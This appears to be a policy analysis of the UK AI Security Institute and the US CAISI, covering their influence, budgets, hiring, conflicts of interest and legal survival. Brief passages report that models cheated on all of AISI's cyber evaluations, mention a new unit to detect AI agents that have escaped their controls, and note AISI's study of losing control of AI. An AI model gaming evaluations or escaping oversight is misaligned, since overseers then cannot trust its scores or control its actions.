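Britain's position on human control of AI seems to have changed between September and November. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* on 22 September that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. The next day, in a letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ten weeks later, human control was the first of Burnham's principles.

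AISI may have changed Burnham's mind, but so may other influences, including the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne's committee had published a report on 18 November, and Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the report set out many of the principles the prime minister picked up. Burnham credited AISI, the labs and other leaders more or less together.

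Comparing Burnham's principles with the report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives a slightly better idea of who influenced what. His principles cover the committee's calls for incident reporting and independent verification, both of which could begin with a request to companies. His announcement left out the statutory right of access to models and the power to stop a release, which the committee had also called for and companies would have resisted.

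### Why influence is hard to measure

Much of a unit's advice leaves no public trace. Jade Leung, who also advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, told The New York Times that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology was moving compared with governments. If she told Starmer the same thing and he dropped a bad idea as a result, the public record would not show it. People who study influence through announcements would miss her role, and might credit a public letter published the same week.

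The main difficulty with companies is knowing what they would have done anyway. If AISI reports 12 flaws in a new model and the developer fixes ten before release, that looks like a success rate of 83%. But if the company's own testers had already found six of the ten, and outside researchers would have reported another two before launch, only two of the fixes depended on AISI. The two unfixed flaws may be more informative than the ten fixed ones, because they show what happens when a company disagrees with the testers or thinks a fix would cost too much.

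Findings could also understate the units' influence if developers strengthen their safeguards because they expect a test. A short list of findings could therefore mean that the testers are useless or that companies take them very seriously.

The White House may have accidentally created a way to check whether AISI's early testing helps. In September AISI apparently missed pre-release testing of four models. If its staff test those models now, they can count the serious flaws that the developers and the American testers missed, and compare that count with the number left in models that AISI tested before launch. If the four models have many more of these flaws, AISI's early testing was probably doing some good. Four models are too few to prove much, and the developers may have expected AISI to test them later. The comparison would still be better evidence than what companies choose to put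 in their system cards.

### Records that would help

AISI and CAISI could keep a standard record of every serious flaw they report. It would include the date of the report, whether the developer already knew about the flaw, what the developer replied, and when the developer fixed it. It would also show whether the testers tried the attack again after the fix, since a patch can stop one version of an attack but not another. The institutes could use these records and the models' release dates to calculate the fix rate, which is now missing. They could publish the totals every six months without describing any attack.

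Checking whether the units' findings change release decisions would require a record from inside the company. Most large developers already hold a meeting where someone senior approves a launch. The minutes could record what the government testers had reported by then and whether the launch date moved because of it. Companies wouldn't want to publish this, but an auditor or a parliamentary committee could read it in confidence.

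The most useful habit for governments would be to write advice down and publish it later, perhaps after a year, with secrets removed. Burnham's release of AISI's letter was welcome, but he chose a letter that supported what he was about to announce. A prime minister who received an equally alarming letter and decided to do nothing would be unlikely to ask for it to be published. In the American case, it would help to see CAISI's assessment of Fable 5 and a list of the officials who had read it by 12 June.

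## Can small units afford the staff and computing they need?

Recording every flaw and retesting after every fix would take a lot of staff time, and the American unit, CAISI, has much less of it than the British one, AISI. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

### Regular budgets and one-off money

The AI Security Institute receives £66 million each financial year. It also has priority access to public supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, though other researchers use those machines too.

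CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. Congress provided $10 million of this as regular funding, and the rest came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. If Congress repeated its 2026 funding, CAISI would lose a third of its money.

The president's budget request for 2027 is higher, at $27 million. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for a "limited" CAISI that ran basic tests for the most serious risks, and that doing everything in the administration's own AI plan would cost at least $84 million a year. The White House prepared its request before Mythos came out.

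In June the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law but put off changes to its funding, according to Roll Call (2026). A House rule limited the bill to authorizing $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate bill. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

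The EU's AI Office is harder to compare. The European Commission said in 2025 that more than 125 people worked there, but they include lawyers, economists and officials who promote the use of AI. AISI has more than 100 technical staff alone. In 2025 the Office also offered outside contractors about €9 million to help it assess the dangers of general-purpose models.

Britain's chancellor, John Healey, promised more than £700 million for AI in his Budget on 28 October. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, lists security measures that add up to about £480 million, a quarter of which (£120 million) goes to AISI. Most of the rest will pay for defences, including £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A separate £40 million will fund a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect AI agents that have escaped their controls. That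 unit will probably try to hire many of the same people as AISI.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that the £120 million will support research and technical standards as well as testing, but does not give the period the money covers. AISI's budget will rise to about £106 million a year if the money is spread over three years, or to £186 million if it all comes in one year, with a steep drop afterwards.

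### Budgets and Anthropic's revenue

AISI's yearly budget is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. Anthropic takes in that much in less than half a day, based on its reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour.

| Money | In dollars | Hours of Anthropic's revenue |
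|---|---|---|
| CAISI's regular funding, 2026 | $10 million | 1.3 |
| CAISI's funding with the loan, 2026 | $15 million | 1.9 |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI, per year | $84 million | 10.9 |
| AISI's regular yearly budget | $89 million | 11.5 |
| AISI's extra money in the October Budget | $161 million | 20.9 |

Anthropic's revenue is vastly larger than AISI's budget, but the gap is a poor measure of whether AISI can do its job. AISI doesn't need as much money to find problems in a model because, unlike Anthropic, it doesn't have to train models or run them for millions of customers. Whether a unit has enough money for testing depends more on what one thorough evaluation costs and how many it has to do. The gap matters more for hiring, because Anthropic can outbid the government for almost anyone it wants.

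### What a thorough evaluation costs

If ten testers spent six weeks on a new model, their time would cost CAISI about $400,000. This estimate uses IFP's assumption that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including a $195,200 salary and overheads.

The computing can be cheap. A summary of AISI's cyber tests from March, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, puts the average cost at about $10 per attempt and the highest at $60. Giving a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 at the average price.

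At roughly $410,000 per model, testing 20 models a year would cost about $8 million, which is 9% of AISI's regular budget but more than half of CAISI's 2026 funding. The real cost could easily be twice as high because several risks need their own specialists. AISI could still afford that, but CAISI would have little or nothing left for its other duties.

The testers also need tools. IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI sets aside $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running the tests and monitoring the field. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained part of the reason in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The institute first adapted public hacking puzzles, in which the player breaks into a flawed program to find a hidden piece of text, but these were too simple to show what an advanced model could do to a real company. AISI therefore began to build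 cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with different operating systems and software that detects intruders.

IFP expects many tests to last for years without a major update, so CAISI could later move the engineers who built them to other work. AISI's experience suggests that this is optimistic, at least for hacking tests, since AISI was already replacing its first puzzles a little over a year after its founding.

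Staff also have to read the results, which can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff can't rely on the scores alone.

### How larger computing budgets change the result

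The same month, AISI published a briefing on another way that scores can mislead. An AI agent works in steps, typing a command, reading the result and deciding what to try next. Each step uses tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers limit how many tokens the agent can use and record a failure if it reaches the limit before finishing, even though it might have succeeded with more.

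In March, AISI and the security company Irregular had tried raising these limits on hacking tasks. According to AISI, both older and newer models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more and were still improving at the highest limits. Models solved about 8% of AISI's harder tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to the summary that gives the $10 average.

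For the July briefing, the AI Security Institute tested models with large budgets on software engineering, mathematics, academic and healthcare tasks as well as hacking. It found that fixed-budget tests can systematically understate what models can do. However, The Decoder reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks.

Suppose a government is concerned about any model that can break into at least 45% of AISI's test networks. With 10 million tokens per attempt, a new model breaks into 40%, so the government is not concerned. With 50 million, the same model breaks into 48%. It is equally dangerous in both cases, and a criminal group or a foreign army could afford the extra tokens.

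AISI concluded that anyone reading a cyber risk score should know the computing budget behind it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It now tests frontier models at several budgets, which also helps testers anticipate what attackers could do as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls to a tenth of today's, an attack that now costs $1,000 will cost $100, and many more people will be able to try it.

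Larger token budgets could raise the cost of testing. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, an attempt at 5 billion tokens would cost about $1,000. The 1,000 attempts in the earlier example would then cost $1 million, more than twice as much as the testers' time. IFP's plan implies less than $6 million a year for all of CAISI's computing, which would pay for five or six evaluations of that size. IFP assumed that staff would be the main expense, but AISI's results suggest that this may not stay true.

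AISI's access to supercomputers helps it test open-weight models, which it can download and run on public machines. It helps less with closed models, because developers generally keep them on their own computers and charge for using them. To run large tests of closed models, AISI would have to pay the company it was testing or ask for free use.

Such help can be large. The government is putting £100 million into the new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting it with up to £200 million in model credits. This may be a good arrangement for the lab, because it will detect biological threats and won't judge its donors' models. A similar arrangement would be bad for AISI, because a developer could limit an unwelcome test by giving it fewer credits.

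### Pay and hiring

AISI's usual pay limit of £145,000 is worth almost exactly the same as the $195,200 salary in IFP's plan for CAISI. Both are high for a government but low for an AI company. A researcher who left a job paying £1 million a year for either salary would take a pay cut of at least 85%.

The government pays more for a few posts. A 2026 advertisement for AISI's *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000, while one for its director offered £100,000 to £162,500. The head of research could earn at least £67,500 more than the director. The science department offered up to £174,000 for a director general responsible for all of its AI policy, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

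AISI also needed to hire faster than the civil service normally does. British law requires officials to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, which can take months. The specialists AISI sought expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, grant exceptions. For senior jobs, the commission normally approves each exception individually. In 2024 the commission and AISI began to try "class approvals", which let AISI fill a small number of posts without seeking approval for each person. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The commission later raised the number of exceptions and let other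 organisations use the same method. *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, the commission's explanation of the policy, names AI as a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the most senior of these appointments, including those of 15 people who joined AISI between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally for directors, who may run a large part of a department, but AISI also gave it to software and research engineers. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments.

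Short contracts probably make a job at AISI easier to accept, since people give up two years at a company rather than a whole career there. They also bring in people who know how the labs work now, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain must "constantly refresh" its capabilities. But if everyone on a team of 60 had a two-year contract, the team would have to replace 30 people or persuade them to stay every year. Building a cyber range and learning to get the best out of a new model can each take months, so some testers would leave soon after becoming fully productive.

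AISI has had high turnover at the top. Ollie Ilott left the directorship for a more senior job in the department in August 2025, and Adam Beaumont of GCHQ became interim director the next month. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

### Testers who come from the companies and may go back

Many of the people who know most about frontier models learned it at the companies that build them. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

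But former employees may still have friends or shares at their old company, or a grievance against it. Others may suspect them even if they do nothing wrong. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a decision reportedly connected to his past at Anthropic.

A case in Britain raised the question of people moving from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to what the MP Chi Onwurah called a global lobbying role, and he intended to stay at ARIA. In her 4 September letter about the Hugging Face hack, published by the House of Commons, she said this created "a clear conflict of interest".

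She asked how the government had assessed the conflict before agreeing to it, and what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable things about the research ARIA funds. She also asked whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to handle through recusal, where a person stays out of particular decisions.

The code of conduct for board members of British public bodies relies heavily on recusal. Members must declare their interests and withdraw from discussions in which they have a financial stake, and they must not misuse information they gain in the job. The Business Appointment Rules can require civil servants to get permission for new jobs for up to two years after they leave. The government can impose conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying former colleagues, but it has few ways to punish someone who ignores them.

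American rules are stricter about officials who join from industry. They normally bar new officials from cases involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. It is also a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests. A CAISI researcher who still held OpenAI shares would have to be careful even about working on a rival's model, since a bad result for the rival could raise the value of those shares.

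Recusal can work for the chair of a research funder, who can leave the room when an AI project comes up, although at ARIA that may happen often. It works less well in a small testing team. If three people at an institute know how OpenAI trains its models and all three used to work there, recusal keeps the institute's best experts out of the tests where they would be most useful.

Recusal also can't resolve conflicts of interest involving future employers. A tester with eight months left on a contract may hope for a job at any of the leading labs, and can't withdraw from testing all of them. Evidence from other agencies is mixed on how much this matters. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later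 joined firms defending companies had generally been tougher in their earlier cases, perhaps to show their skill.

AISI's testers may be more like the lawyers, because they can impress a company by breaking its safeguards. The temptation to favour a company is probably stronger for staff who decide how severe a flaw is or whether to publish it. AISI could give those decisions to permanent officials and have someone who has never worked for the developer check the tester's work.

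Some secondees keep a closer tie to the company that lent them because they remain its employees. The competition regulator borrowed 12 lawyers for between five and eight months, according to the commission's list. AISI's 15 recruits were temporary civil servants instead. That arrangement is safer for a body that tests products made by its recruits' former employers, and it is worth the extra cost.

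### Work that suits a small unit

A small unit can contribute a lot to evaluation methods, because one good test works on many models. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes use it, including the one in the US, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If ten organisations use Inspect instead of building their own version, AISI's engineers have done work that would otherwise have taken ten teams.

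Classified tests also suit a small unit, because they need a few people with security clearances and help from weapons experts whom the government already employs. For this reason, IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments.

Spot checks can help a small staff oversee more models. Suppose a unit chooses a quarter of new models at random and examines them thoroughly. A developer that neglects its safeguards on four models in a row has about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of escaping every check, so it has good reason to be careful. But this works only if developers can't refuse a check. Spot checks are also better at deterring ordinary carelessness than at preventing catastrophe, because a very dangerous model might be among the three-quarters that the unit didn't examine.

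The work needed for full coverage is likely to grow much faster than a unit's budget. If six developers each released four models a year, testing every model for five kinds of risk would take AISI 120 evaluations a year. Running each evaluation at three computing budgets would raise that to 360, and doubling the number of developers would raise it to 720. Open-weight models add to the work because other people can retrain them after release, and AISI found this summer that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Monitoring what companies do with unreleased models would also be continuous work.

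Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff. They say it should avoid work such as funding research and leading the use of AI in public services. AISI already has more than £15 million for research grants, and Burnham has since asked it to work on international standards. Each task is reasonable, but the same senior people tend to do all of them.

One proposal is for AISI to help private testing firms grow, and for Britain's national accreditation service to certify those that meet its requirements. Firms could then take on much of the routine testing as the number of models rises, while AISI wrote the tests and reran a sample of them. But the firms would also need engineers, and would be free to pay them more than £145,000.

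## Do such units survive changes of government?

AISI and CAISI have both outlasted the governments that founded them. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. Joe Biden's Commerce Department set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and Donald Trump's has kept it. But since Trump returned to office, CAISI has had two new names, lost two directors within about three months and had to stop publishing its assessments of models. A unit can stay open while losing its work, budget or independence, so its survival is weak evidence that it can still provide oversight.

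### How long government bodies last

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, a 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, concluded that they nearly are. It compared the bodies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only about 15% of the 1923 bodies had disappeared, a risk of roughly 0.3% a year.

Kaufman's method missed many closures because an office that opened in 1933 and closed in 1946, for example, was on neither list. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this problem by tracking the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies (59%) had ended. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it outright or if its name, location and functions all changed together. He did not count agencies that were only renamed or moved whole to another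 department.

Lewis's statistical models cover 6,477 agency-years (one agency existing for one year). Dividing 251 endings by 6,477 gives a rough yearly risk of 3.9%. An agency facing that risk every year would have a 67% chance of lasting ten years (0.961¹⁰), compared with about 97% at Kaufman's rate.

The calculation assumes that every agency faces the same risk at every age, but the risk seems to rise in an agency's early years and then fall. Lewis also left out advisory bodies, research organisations and offices too small for the official government manual, so he might not have counted a unit like CAISI. Small bodies are probably easier to close, in which case 67% is too optimistic for them. On the other hand, some closures raised the status of an agency's work by moving it into a larger agency. For example, the government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement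 Administration.

An agency's yearly risk was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Agencies in the data spent about 46% of their years under such a president, so the 3.9% average works out to roughly 3% a year under a president of the original party and 5% under one from a different party. At 5% a year, an agency has about an 81% chance of surviving a four-year term. The risk was much higher if one party had controlled both the White House and Congress when the agency was created and the other party now controlled both.

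So even an unfriendly president usually leaves an agency in place. A testing unit may be more likely to be ignored or understaffed for four years than to be closed.

### Laws, orders and powers

An agency's legal origin also affects how long it lasts. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, found that agencies created by Congress had lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 years for those created by department heads and 8.8 years for those created by presidents through executive order. All three figures are too low, because many of the agencies still existed when the data ended. CAISI belongs with the agencies created by department heads, since it rests on decisions by the Commerce Department. The SI Force is closest to those created by executive order.

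Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies with a statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive 15 years than those without one. Lewis controlled for each agency's size, its type of work and the politics at its founding, to try to account for the possibility that Congress might legislate for bodies that would have lasted anyway.

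In the same study, a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Companies may come to rely on a regulator's decisions and resist its closure, or governments may create regulators mainly for problems they expect to last. Either way, the advisers and testers in this debate lack the regulatory powers that long-lived agencies tend to have.

A body can also start without a law and become hard to remove. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961. By the time Congress moved to put the agency into law, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and closing it would have meant a fight with its supporters.

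CAISI has supporters too, including OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding. This may help CAISI survive, but it could also create a conflict of interest, because CAISI tests OpenAI's models. If the center's budget depended on developers speaking up for it, its staff would have a reason to avoid annoying them.

### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

In Britain, a new minister can put an agency at risk even without an election. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied executive agencies, which carry out government work at arm's length from ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make closure more likely, and the replacement agencies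 performed no better than the old ones. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

AISI is not an executive agency, but on these findings it should have been in danger, because it gets plenty of media attention and nearly all its money comes from the government. Good work alone might not have saved it, since a new government closed Tony Blair's Delivery Unit in 2010 despite the unit's record on hospital waiting times.

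The AI Safety Institute may have survived because ministers could make their mark on it without replacing it. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. He could present a "revitalised" institute as his own while keeping the staff and agreements he had inherited. It probably also helped that Labour and the Conservatives did not disagree much about the dangers of frontier AI.

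### Four American offices

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 to 1995. It had a founding statute and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, but neither protected it in 1995, when a new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding it. About 140 people lost their jobs. Congress never repealed the statute, so the office's duties are still set out in law.

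Some of the office's work later resumed at the Government Accountability Office, which began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. A function can therefore continue after its agency closes, but Congress went years without a comparable source of advice.

Barack Obama created the post of White House cyber coordinator in 2009, without a statute, to bring together the many agencies that deal with cyberattacks. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, abolished it, arguing that other officials could do the work. Many members of Congress disagreed, and a law that took effect in January 2021 created a national cyber director, whom the Senate must confirm.

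The new office has lasted through two changes of president, but its survival did not guarantee its support for independent testing. It reportedly made the September 2026 request to keep new models from AISI.

A president can disable an office created by statute without repealing the statute, as happened with the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Trump's White House had disbanded a team for global health security in 2018, and after COVID-19 Congress wanted something more permanent. In December 2022 it created the office by law, inside the White House, and Biden appointed a director and staff the following year. After Trump returned in 2025, his administration left the office without staff, though it still existed in law.

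The Chemical Safety Board has fared better. Congress created it in 1990 to investigate chemical accidents, and like the NTSB, it makes recommendations but cannot fine or regulate anyone. Both Trump administrations proposed closing it, but Congress kept funding it during the first, and its investigators continued their work.

Even so, the board was weaker than the law intended. It should have five members, but from 2020 it had only one for more than a year, and unfinished investigations piled up. Presidents can therefore do a lot of damage to a board they cannot close by leaving its seats empty.

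None of these units' fates depended on its statute alone. The technology office had a statute but closed after losing Congress's support, while the Chemical Safety Board kept that support. The pandemic office needed a president willing to appoint people to it, because Congress could not make the appointments itself.

### New names and old work

By Lewis's definition, neither AISI nor CAISI has ended. AISI changed its name in 2025 and its parent department in 2026, but much of its work stayed the same. CAISI has changed its name twice and revised some of its mission, but it is still part of NIST.

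Kyle said AISI's work "won't change", according to ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). That was mostly true. The institute gained a team working with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and kept studying whether people could lose control of AI, the main subject of its letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026.

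The first American renaming, in June 2025, went further. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took "safety" out of the center's name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him as saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the old institute had no power to limit them. According to NIST, the center also gained the job of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That job fits poorly with testing, because a unit that lobbies foreign governments for an industry may find it harder to persuade them that its judgements of that industry are neutral.

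The second renaming, to CAISSI, seems to have changed little besides wording. The tasks on the center's current page closely match those that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Other agencies have made similar changes. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that ordered the new wording in emails, speeches and job titles but exempted legal language. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

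### CAISI's directors

The changes in leadership matter more than the names. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the center's director. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic.

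The Commerce Department gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that it had decided to move in another direction. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall. The accounts differ on who made the decision and how far Burns had got, but in both, he could lose the job without doing anything wrong.

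Fall announced his resignation in July, after three months in the job, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST. The center still had no permanent director in early November.

This insecurity is normal for a body without a statute. Howell and Lewis looked at 215 agencies that presidents or department heads had created by order, and none had a head with a fixed term. A director in that position can still deliver bad news, but may lose the job for doing so.

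### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

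CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the export controls in June. Its experts might have more influence if they worked with the people making such decisions. AISI moved closer to the head of government when it joined the Cabinet Office, and several months later the prime minister published AISI's warning about losing control of AI.

AISI can still publish its findings, but the American center's public reports stopped in the summer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports critics' fears that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if someone had, because they can no longer compare the center's reports with the government's decisions.

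The halt may have exceptions, since the center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If the administration lets the center criticise Chinese models but not American ones, the center's reports will contain little about the developers it is best placed to influence.

### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would protect

Congress has not formally authorized the center, as FedScoop notes. The AI Security and Innovation Act was the bill that came closest to doing so in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with bipartisan support. The House science committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

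The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", giving the unit its fourth name. The table compares the protection the act would offer with what a future government could still do.

| What the center could lose | What the bill would provide | What a government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence | A center inside NIST, required by law | Let the law expire after five years |
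| Its work | A list of duties, including tests of American and foreign models | Test very few models, since the bill sets no minimum |
| Its budget | Authority for Congress to provide $20 million a year | Provide less, or nothing |
| Its director | A qualified appointee within three months | Dismiss the director at any time |
| Its public voice | Permission to publish assessments | Tell the director not to publish |
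| Its access to officials | A place in White House discussions of AI policy | Listen politely and do something else |

The first row is a real gain. The Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* explains that a president can abolish an office he set up himself but can't override an act of Congress. If the bill became law in spring 2027, it would protect the center from closure by the president who takes office in January 2029, but only until the law expired in spring 2032, before that president's term ended. The center would then need a new law to keep its legal protection.

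The bill would make neglect of the center easier to spot, because the commerce secretary would have to report to two congressional committees each year on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages. If the center ended up like the pandemic office, Congress would at least be told. But the secretary would write the report, so a better version of the bill would let the center's director report to the committees separately, without asking the secretary first.

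The bill would do much less for independence. It would not have protected Burns, because it gives the director no fixed term. It would not have prevented the halt to publication either, because under the bill the director "may" publish an assessment but doesn't have to. Companies could also block the release of any information they had given the center. This veto might keep their engineers willing to talk to the center, but a company could also use it to keep an embarrassing result private.

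Congress could fix the publication problem by requiring a public summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days of a model's release. The center could leave out classified details and instructions that would help an attacker. A president who wanted to keep a finding secret would then have to claim that it was classified, and members of the intelligence committees could check that claim.

Even the modest version may not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. In February, a bipartisan group of senators introduced another bill to put the center into law, according to MeriTalk, and an earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024. The center has had support in both parties for more than two years but still has no statute.

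### Would a fixed term help?

Lewis's 2004 study suggests that agencies whose heads serve fixed terms last longer, though the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that a founding statute helps. A fixed term should also make a director braver. If Burns had been appointed for five years and could be dismissed only for a good reason, the White House would have had to explain why a past job at Anthropic was a good enough one.

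But this protection is limited if the president can dismiss members before their terms end. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, serve six-year terms, and the law requires the board to exist, according to AIP. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all of them at once. Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reports that this left the foundation with no board, director or deputy director.

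Congress could explicitly require the president to have a reason to fire CAISI's director, but the courts might strike that down. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in this way. CAISI's director might have a better case, because the commerce secretary appoints the director and the job carries no power to regulate, but the outcome would still be uncertain.

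### A law for AISI

A statute protects a British body less than it protects an American one. In the United States, a bill to close an agency has to get through both chambers of Congress and usually past the president. A British government with a Commons majority can normally repeal a law it dislikes, and a new government often has such a majority. If AISI were established by statute, ministers who wanted to repeal it would still have to explain publicly to MPs why Britain no longer needed the institute. At present the prime minister could close AISI without a vote.

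The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent forecasts of the public finances, is a useful model. It has about 50 staff and no power over the Treasury. A 2011 law requires it to report and gives it the right to see the government information it needs. The chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a Commons committee. Parliament could give AISI's director the same protection, so that a minister wanting to replace a troublesome director would have to convince MPs from several parties.

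That law still let a government announce large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. Liz Truss's government did so in September 2022, with cuts of about £45 billion. Investors sold British government debt, partly because they could not see how the government would fund the cuts, and the chancellor lost his job three weeks later. In 2024 a Labour government changed the law so that the office can publish an assessment of large tax and spending plans even if the Treasury doesn't ask for one.

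AISI would need the right to publish without a minister's permission even more than the budget office did. Investors reacted within hours when ministers bypassed the budget office's forecasters, but they probably wouldn't sell British debt if ministers ignored a report on an AI model. If AISI had that right, a future prime minister could still reject its advice but could not keep a serious warning from the public.
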